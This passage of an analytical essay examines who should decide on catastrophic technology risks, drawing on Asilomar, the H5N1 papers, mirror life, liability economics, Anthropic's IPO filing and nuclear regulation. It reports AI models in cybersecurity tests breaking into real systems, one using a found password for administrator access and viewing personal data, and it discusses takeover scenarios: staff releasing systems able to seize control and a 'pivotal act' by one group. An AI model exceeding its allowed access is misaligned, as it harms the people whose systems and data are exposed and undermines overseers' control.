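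- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, regardless of who has it.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find odd. Someone who accepts this definition has a reason to gamble on a powerful technology, because going without it would also be a disaster.

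Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men. There is much less evidence about what the world's population thinks, and Cremer and Kemp want more. They argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one small group use its own theory to decide which risks are worth taking. They do not claim that an unpopular view must be false.

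Defenders of the field reply that majorities have been terribly wrong, for example about slavery, and that the scientists who advise governments on climate change are not a cross-section of humanity either. Both points fairly defend holding unusual opinions and giving advice, but they are a weaker defence of acting on those opinions at other people's risk. The opponents of slavery had to persuade parliaments and voters, but a company can switch on a dangerous machine without persuading anyone. Cremer and Kemp add that scholars of existential risk are deliberately gaining influence, and that think tanks pass their advice to the British government.

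Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls utilitarianism at AI companies an "insider threat" in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). If well-being counts equally whoever has it, and future AIs could have far more of it than people, a utilitarian might accept a risk of human extinction to create such AIs. He imagines that if voters decided to keep humans in charge of society, utilitarian staff who thought AIs would rule better might be tempted to release systems capable of taking over.

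His evidence that such people are common is thin. He lists friendships and marriages linking senior staff at Anthropic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many utilitarian members. He also writes that its members have favoured fellow utilitarians when hiring at other companies. These links show a close social network but not what its members would do in a crisis. He quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. These estimates are one person's impressions. Hendrycks concedes that possibly none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

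In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion of the essay, one reply is that effective altruists worry about human extinction more than almost anyone. Another is that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs may be unable to feel anything, or may suffer. A third is that even someone who wanted happy AIs to replace people would have to make AI safe first, since an AI with the wrong goals would have no reason to promote anyone's well-being. One commenter objects that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because its conclusions are unwelcome, when slave owners would have found them unwelcome too. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that gives more moral weight to those one is more closely connected to. On another commenter's reading, it gives the family dog about 75 per cent as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

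Whether utilitarians take more or fewer risks depends mostly on how they value AI lives. Kent's limit became ten million times stricter once he included future human lives, so a utilitarian who cares about those lives should be extremely cautious. But if AIs could replace those people and live equally good lives, human extinction would destroy much less of what she values, and her caution could largely disappear. Most people would presumably want to know which of these views an AI company's staff hold. Hendrycks is right that a group can sincerely oppose extinction and still accept a trade that the public would refuse. If the staff share the same values, their errors, or at least their judgements, are correlated in the sense of the table above, and a vote among them would not correct this.

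### Secrecy and loyalty

Secrecy shuts out the public, as it did before the Trinity test, and it can also keep insiders from correcting each other. Even people in the same room often fail to share what they know. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018), group members keep information to themselves because they take what others say as evidence and because they fear disapproval.

The first can mislead a group of reasonable people. Suppose that a company's engineers say in turn whether a system is safe, and that each has a 75 per cent chance of being right on her own. The first two call it safe. The third has seen signs of danger, but two people as reliable as she is disagree, so she sensibly goes along with them. Everyone after her has the same reason to agree. If the system is dangerous, there is a one in 16 chance that the first two will both be wrong and that every later engineer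 will agree with them, however many there are. If 15 engineers instead wrote down their opinions before anyone spoke, the majority would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

Fear of disapproval is worse in a secret project, because a doubter has to trust her colleagues or betray them by checking her worries with someone outside. But some secrets protect the public. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, arguing that secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without scrutiny. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had decided not to reveal it. The magazine may have been right about the elite, but by publishing the mechanism it took a risk on everyone's behalf.

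The remedies for the curse therefore have a drawback. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless. If he had imagined a vote among the officials with access to the papers, he would probably have kept them secret. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede that deferring to the group can strengthen groups that are already too powerful. Society is better off, for instance, if mafia bosses find it hard to cooperate. One answer is to include outsiders in the imagined vote, since the American public might well have wanted Ellsberg to publish. This works for evidence of official failure, which the public can judge once it sees it, but not for instructions for making a weapon, which nobody can show to the voters without releasing them.

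### Asilomar, 1975

Insiders do sometimes hold back. In the early 1970s biologists at Stanford and in San Francisco learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody had been harmed, and most thought direct harm unlikely. But in 1974 Paul Berg, whose Stanford laboratory had done some of the first work, led a group of scientists who publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they could discuss the dangers. As far as anyone knows, all of them complied (Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). Berg acknowledged that the pause might mean losing worthwhile research.

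The discussion took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists who could not report freely at the time. In three days they agreed to match the safety precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk, to develop safer organisms for the work, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments, such as some with DNA from disease-causing organisms. American regulation followed their recommendations, and regulation in much of the world broadly did too.

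The organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, wrote that the meeting treated the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". Some critics also suspect that the scientists acted early to avoid stricter outside rules. Even if they did, they accepted real limits on their own work before anyone forced them to. They were well qualified to decide how to contain a bacterium, but they had no special qualification for deciding whether anyone should alter human genes, and they did not consult others who might have had a view.

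### The bird flu papers, 2012

In 2011 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether it could become able to spread easily between people. Their results might help health officials recognize a dangerous strain, but they might also help someone make one.

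The US government sought advice from its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which consisted mostly of scientists and doctors, with some experts in law and security. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In January leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year.

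In March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It backed revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full. The board had some good reasons to change its mind. The new version of Fouchier's paper made clear that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died, and officials had found no workable way to give the details only to those who needed them. But Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that government officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce this result. The National Institutes of Health, which ran the board, had also paid for both experiments.

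The board was deciding whether to publish work that the teams had already finished. No comparable body had considered beforehand the larger question of whether anyone should make the viruses. By the time outsiders heard of the danger, the viruses existed and many people knew roughly how to make them.

### Mirror life

Scientists warned about mirror life much earlier. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, in which case it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

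Nobody can yet make a mirror cell. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for such work. They included immunologists, ecologists and plant disease specialists as well as people who build synthetic cells. Some of them, such as Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

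They did not ask for a ban on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. That left open how close researchers may come to making a living mirror cell. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists debated where to draw the line, including whether to allow mirror ribosomes, which are mirror versions of the machinery cells use to build proteins. The original group could only advise, so it also left others to decide how to stop a laboratory that ignored the warning.

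Mirror life is the best evidence that insiders can restrain themselves, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The work was at least a decade from success, few laboratories were capable of it, and researchers gave up little by stopping, since most of the expected benefits would come from mirror molecules rather than living cells. AI companies, by contrast, have powerful rivals, products on sale and investors to satisfy. Alexander notes that some of their leaders have called for a coordinated slowdown, which suggests they see the danger of a race but do not think they can end it by stopping alone.

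### The case for trusting insiders

Specialists identified the danger in each of these cases. Voters without their training could not have worked out that nitrogen might burn or that an immune system might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. A rule barring insiders from the decision would exclude the people who understand it best. Public debate may also come too late or go badly.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has gone further and defended action by a small group. He would prefer that a competent worldwide collaboration manage the arrival of AI that matches or surpasses people. Since none exists, he argued, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He thought some developers might have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that stops everyone else from destroying the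 world with the same technology. He doubted that a committee would do better.

He thought that group should end the emergency and then leave decisions about what the future should be like to a process that allows for moral progress. We would not, for example, want the ancient Romans to have fixed their morals for all time. He had some confidence that the group would hand over these decisions, because a team able to make such an AI safe would have to be exceptionally competent and sane, and he expected people like that to see why they should give up their power.

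Soares is right that doing nothing is also a choice, and a bystander who can stop a runaway train does not need a vote first. But the bystander can see the train, while a small group has to judge for itself whether there is an emergency, whether its AI is safe and whether its plan will work, and it could be wrong about each. If several groups reason this way, the first to act will probably be the one most confident in its own system, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. The team's competence is little reassurance, because a team that can control an AI may not be willing to give up control of the world, and nobody could test that willingness in advance. Stopping every rival by force would also impose enormously on people who had not agreed to it.

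By 2025 Soares wanted governments to act. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, and calls for an aggressive policy response to prevent it.

The emergency argument is much stronger when it supports restraint. Adamala needed nobody's permission to abandon her mirror cell, and if her fears were exaggerated, someone could resume the work later. Berg's colleagues could likewise postpone their experiments without permission and resume them later. An insider who goes ahead with a dangerous project relies on the same expert knowledge, but if she is wrong, other people are harmed by the mistake and may have no chance to correct it.

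## Who gains and who pays

People who judge a risk correctly and share the public's values may still accept more danger than the public would, if they keep some of the gains and others bear most of the losses. Extinction would be the largest possible socialised loss, meaning a loss that falls on the public although private parties received the matching gains. Taxpayers bore losses of this kind when they rescued banks in 2008.

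### The break-even risk

Suppose that a company can launch a technology that will earn it *B* if all goes well and cost it *L* if there is a disaster. Let *p* be the chance of disaster. On average, the launch pays if:

(1 − p) × B > p × L, or p < B ÷ (B + L)

If the company expects to gain $1 trillion and has $1 trillion to lose, it breaks even at:

1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%

The same formula works for the world as a whole. Suppose that the technology would bring everyone together $100 trillion in benefits, including the company's trillion, and that a disaster would kill all 8 billion people. If each life counts as $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion, and the world breaks even at:

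100 ÷ (100 + 8,000) = 1.2%

Any risk between 1.2 and 50 per cent is then worth taking for the company but not for the world. These numbers are only illustrative, and the table shows the effect of changing one of them.

| Change to the starting figures | Company breaks even at | World breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.2% |
| The company can lose only $100 billion | 91% | 1.2% |
| The company gains only $100 billion | 9% | 1.2% |
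| The world gains $1,000 trillion | 50% | 11% |
| Each life counts as $10 million | 50% | 0.12% |

One could argue that the world's limit should be higher or lower. A gain of $100 trillion is only about one year of world economic output, which is low for a technology that might bring benefits for decades. But $1 million is also low for a life, at least by the standards of American regulators, who use more than $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The limit would reach 50 per cent only if the benefits were worth as much as the lives of everyone on Earth. Bostrom, who considers lives of 1,400 years, might say that the benefits could be worth that much.

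A race with rivals pushes the company's limit higher still.

### A company cannot pay more than it owns

In the example, the world stands to lose 80 times what it could gain. To have the same reason for caution, the company would have to expect a disaster to cost it $80 trillion. Courts normally create that kind of expectation by making people pay for the harm they cause. In 1986 the Harvard economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when the harm exceeds the assets of the person or company responsible. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, because a court can't collect money that the defendant doesn't have.

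Suppose that a company could spend $3 billion on safety and thereby cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. That would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so the company ought to do it. But if it owns only $100 billion, the most a court could take is $100 billion, and the precaution saves the company only:

0.5% × $100 billion = $0.5 billion

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause can do better financially by skipping a precaution. Shavell found that such "judgment-proof" companies also take up dangerous activities too readily and have little reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay.

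Whether a precaution is worthwhile for a company depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The $3 billion precaution is worthwhile under strict liability only for a company that owns at least $600 billion. Under negligence, $300 billion is enough, because a careful company owes nothing. But a court applying the negligence rule has to decide what counts as reasonable care, and for a new technology there may be no agreed standard.

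Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, illustrates how much an AI company could pay in compensation. It went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Mowshowitz calculated from its accounts that it had about $131 billion on hand before the sale (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). At $1 million a life, that would compensate for about 131,000 deaths. Courts could also seize the rest of the business, but a company that had just caused a catastrophe would sell for far less than $1.5 trillion. Even the full $1.5 trillion would come to only about $188 for each person on Earth.

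The shareholders' own money is safer than the company's. Someone who bought a share for $83 can lose at most $83, however many people the company harms. Investors who sold their shares in the offering received cash that later victims would find very hard to recover.

Extinction would leave no court to hear a claim at all.

### What Anthropic told its investors

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the risks to buyers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks among the 335 in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 in that of SpaceX, a rival that raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It called its own safeguards "incomplete" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC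 filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026) and warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" (Kornbluh, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, 2026).

Because the law protects investors, Anthropic describes harm to humanity largely as a threat to its business. For example, it says that models that improve too fast for its safety measures could lead to accidents, regulation or a damaged reputation that "could adversely affect our business". *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also warned that delaying or withholding a model for more testing might hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice ("Concerns have been raised"). *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks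 to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

Fuller disclosure to investors would probably not make them much more cautious about extinction. If everyone dies, shares, bonds and cash all become worthless. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent therefore has financial reason to compare only what each will be worth if humanity survives. Anthropic's shares sold for more than the expected price, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This demand for the shares is not evidence that the buyers thought extinction unlikely. Smaller disasters are different because lawsuits and bans would hurt Anthropic's shares more than other investments.

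*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. On the illustrative figures, a company should take a risk of that size, but the world should refuse it. This does not mean that Amodei's reasoning is based on profit, since his estimate covers AI from any developer, and the founders told investors that they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers.

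Anthropic also has a legal duty to consider more than profit. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, allows only stockholders with a large enough holding to sue over that balance, so people whose lives the company endangers cannot enforce the duty unless they own enough shares.

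OpenAI began the same process with a confidential filing in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). In a Fortune article (2026), a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose all the risks in how it is governed. They worried that the SEC's proposed rules would require less disclosure from the most valuable companies. Their request, too, was for information about the consequences for investors.

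### Insiders would die too

Like the physicists at Trinity, the people who run an AI company would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they would bear part of the loss themselves. The neighbours of a chemical plant lack this safeguard when its owners live a thousand miles away. But the people who run an AI company could also gain far more than others.

If everyone shared the $100 trillion equally, each person would gain $12,500. Someone who values her life at $1 million should then accept a risk of up to 1.2 per cent, the same as the world's limit. Now take an employee whose shares would gain $100 million. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's offering left hundreds of employees with more than that. Rich people usually value their lives more highly in money, so suppose that she values hers at $1 billion. Her limit is still:

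0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) = 9%

That is more than seven times the limit for an ordinary person, even though she values her life at a thousand times as much money.

The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of money on people who are already rich. In Jones's models, extra consumption adds less and less to well-being, and someone with $100 million may hardly notice another $100 million. But founders and senior researchers can also gain fame, power over how the technology develops, and the satisfaction of curing diseases.

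### Making companies pay for the danger

Legislators could make it easier for victims to sue. According to Kornbluh, a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would make AI developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, and Senator Mark Kelly would hold companies liable if they knowingly hide serious risks. Strict liability would go further. Victims would not have to show that the company had been careless or had hidden anything, which helps when nobody can say what careful AI development looks like.

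But strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns, and if it could, it might make the company too cautious. A company that had to pay for all 8 billion lives but kept only $1 trillion of the benefits, a hundredth of the total, would refuse any risk above 0.0125 per cent, which is a hundredth of the world's limit. It would therefore turn down some gambles that were good for everyone.

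The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round the limit on what companies can pay in 2024. If an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been an enormous one, Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it still exists and has money. To make the average payment equal the expected harm, the court would set:

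punitive damages = expected harm too large to compensate ÷ chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit

Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. If we value extinction at $8,000 trillion, the expected harm is $8 billion. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit, the damages should be $80 billion, which Anthropic could pay. But if the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the damages come to $800 trillion, which nobody could pay. The method works for very small risks but fails at the levels many AI researchers consider likely.

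It also depends on a smaller accident coming first as a warning, and an AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would never cause one. If a warning did come, the jury would have to decide how close it had been to catastrophe, a question on which experts disagree by enormous factors. For example, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had set. The damages would vary greatly depending on whether the jury agreed with a victims' lawyer who called this a near miss or a company lawyer who called it a test with faulty boundaries.

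American law would also have to change to allow the damages Weil proposes, which could be millions of times the compensation for the actual harm. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times that compensation.

Compulsory insurance would collect money before any accident. An insurer that had to pay for disasters would have reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant also protects her neighbours, but she gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the street does benefit, because it pays fewer claims when it prevents fires.

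AI disasters could be too large for insurers to cover. In a filing quoted by Nolan, Anthropic warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover one. Insurers are already withdrawing cover for smaller claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Semafor reported that Anthropic was to pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors out of its own funds.

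A government that required more cover than insurers will sell would in effect ban the technology. If it required less, the public would bear any losses above the insured amount, as it does under the American cap on liability for nuclear accidents. No amount of required cover would address the risk of extinction. Insurers base their prices on the claims they expect, and nobody would be left to make a claim, so they would have no financial reason to charge for that risk.

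### Who would receive the benefits

Most inventions benefit the public more than their inventors, though critics of AI companies sometimes speak as if the gains were private and only the danger were public. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers received nearly all the rest.

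The break-even example allows for this, since the company keeps only 1 per cent of the benefits. The world's limit is still 1.2 per cent because it also bears nearly all of the loss. Nordhaus's finding suggests that companies are too timid with harmless inventions, because they ignore what customers gain. With a technology that could cause extinction, the company in the example ignores 99 per cent of the gain but 99.99 per cent of the loss.

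Nobody knows whether AI companies will keep as small a share of the benefits they create as innovators have in the past. If Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion were 2.2 per cent of the benefits it will create, those benefits would be worth about $68 trillion, and nearly all of that would go to other people. But investors may expect the company to keep a much larger share, or they may have paid too much.

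AI companies so far face plenty of competition. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 at 11 per cent, which is modest for a successful software company, and Mills notes that customers can reduce their use fairly quickly. That could change if one company's AI became good enough to improve itself and rivals could no longer catch up. Mowshowitz thinks such self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan. AI could also replace much paid work. A translator would then benefit from cheap AI as a customer but lose her income. An estimate based on the past half-century of inventions may not capture that loss. Anthropic warns in its filing that AI could concentrate wealth and power "both within and between countries", as Nolan reports.

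If the benefits did not spread by themselves, companies could promise to share them. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a windfall clause, a company's advance commitment to give away part of any profits above an extraordinary level, such as 1 per cent of the world's output. Few companies expect to earn that much, so the promise costs little to make. The clause would also reduce the temptation to gamble. A company that gave away half of its $1 trillion gain would break even at a 33 per cent risk instead of 50. But to lower its limit to the world's 1.2 per cent, it would have to give away almost 99 per cent of the gain.

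A windfall clause pays out only if the gamble succeeds, so it would not compensate anyone for a disaster. People may also doubt that a company earning a large share of the world's income would keep its promise, or that any government could force it to. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned everything above that to the nonprofit that controlled it. In 2025, expecting far larger profits, it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter of the company.

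## What nuclear oversight shows

Electricity companies that run reactors also keep the profits from a technology whose worst accidents would mostly harm other people. But they can't switch on a reactor until a public body licenses it, even if their managers think the risk is worth taking. Governments took decades to build this arrangement, and it has sometimes failed badly.

### A regulator that wanted reactors built

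In 1954 the US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the job of protecting the public. In its history of the subject, the NRC concludes that the jobs "proved to be incompatible" when one agency did all three.

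In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, found too little evidence that it could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three to one, on condition that the applicants settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, said the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit so early, but that waiting might delay "a very important program". According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld the experts' report from the governor of Michigan and from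 the congressional committee that supervised the agency. In 1966, after the reactor had started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

The AEC cared about safety. According to the NRC, however, promotion always seemed more urgent to AEC officials because they found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than to assume that anyone would build the reactors.

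In late 1970 and early 1971, Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the original coolant, and never reached the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while utilities were pressing for faster licences. When the news came out, the AEC had to hold 135 days of hearings, which showed that its own experts disagreed about the cooling rules.

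Critics compared the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon wanted a new agency for a different reason, to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo. In October 1974, President Ford signed a law splitting the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The AEC's promotional work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

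### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The new regulator inherited an unfinished estimate of the chance of a severe accident. In 1972 the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce it. According to the American Nuclear Society, an AEC official, Stephen Hanauer, had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

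Rasmussen's team divided possible accidents into steps and estimated the chance of each. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive that it revised in 1992, gives a simple example of the method. Suppose that a reactor's main water pumps fail once in 100 years, and that its automatic shutdown fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance of both is:

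1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million per year

This is correct only if the failures are independent. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including systems meant to back each other up.

The final Reactor Safety Study appeared that October. It estimated that each reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year, and that an American had a one in 5 billion chance per year of being killed by an accident at any of 100 reactors. Its summary compared this risk with the much larger risks from fires, dam failures and air crashes.

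The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure the study had greatly understated its margins of error. According to an NRC summary, they also found that Rasmussen's team had sometimes ignored or evaded sound criticism. The electricity industry's research institute replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic and, if too optimistic, were off by a factor of four at most.

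In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable, according to a statement quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

Two months later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant poured out, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut the emergency cooling almost completely. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area.

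American power reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of a core melt in that time was only about 2 per cent. One accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it makes a higher rate more likely. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, although the study had drawn attention to small leaks and human error. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected and passed on the lessons. After the accident, the NRC tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study operating data.

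### What the NRC decided was safe enough

Congress had required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident urged the NRC to state its aims more clearly, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the first numerical safety goals in 1980. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency then held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft for comment in 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983 and adopted the final policy in 1986.

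Under that policy, living near a reactor should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. The risk to society should also be comparable to or less than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives go with these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
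- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the first objective works out at:

1/2,000 × 0.001 = 1 in 2 million per year

The equivalent for cancer is about one in 500,000. The draft would have averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. That would have made the objective easier to meet, because people farther away face less danger.

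The drafts also said that the chance of a core melt should normally be below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The commissioners left this out of the final policy, though the NRC continued to use the figure as a benchmark. They proposed a limit of one in a million for a large release of radioactivity. Like the limits on AI models discussed earlier, these figures look different for a whole industry. For 100 reactors running for 40 years, the chance of at least one core melt is:

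1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 33%

The chance of a large release is 0.4 per cent. The NRC was therefore willing to accept a fair chance of another Three Mile Island, but not of another Chernobyl.

The advisory committee's 1980 proposal had also given extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident with 1,000 deaths would count as about 4,000. The same rule would count human extinction, at 8 billion deaths, as almost 100 times that many. The final policy has no such weighting, and its objectives limit only the average risk to each person.

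The NRC uses the goals to judge its rules, but meeting them is not itself a condition for a licence. Nobody voted on them either, but people near a plant have had other ways to object. After Three Mile Island, every plant needed an evacuation plan for the area within ten miles. New York State refused to help plan for Shoreham, a finished reactor on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed never to operate it. Massachusetts also refused to help plan for Seabrook, over the border in New Hampshire, because the evacuation zone included some of Massachusetts's crowded beaches. In 1988 the NRC changed its rules so that it could accept a utility's own evacuation plan, and it later licensed Seabrook despite the state's objections.

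### Britain's three bands of risk

Britain was more explicit about who should judge the risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive publish the level of risk it would tolerate. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". In the resulting guide, the Executive accepted that such judgements are "not matters for experts alone" and that the final judgement belongs to the people who have to bear the risk.

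The scheme divides a person's yearly risk of death from a plant into three bands.

| Yearly risk to a member of the public | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Stop or change the activity, because the risk is unacceptable |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Keep up precautions; the risk is broadly acceptable |

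In the middle band, the operator must keep making improvements unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. HSE calls such a risk "tolerable" rather than "acceptable", meaning that people put up with it in return for some benefit and expect someone to keep trying to reduce it.

Officials based the upper limit on the risks of dangerous jobs. The highest risk of death that substantial groups of workers ordinarily accepted was about one in 1,000 a year, and officials reasoned that the public should face no more than a tenth of that. This limit, about one in 10,000 a year, happened to match the risk of dying in a traffic accident. After another inquiry, they set a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000 for new nuclear stations.

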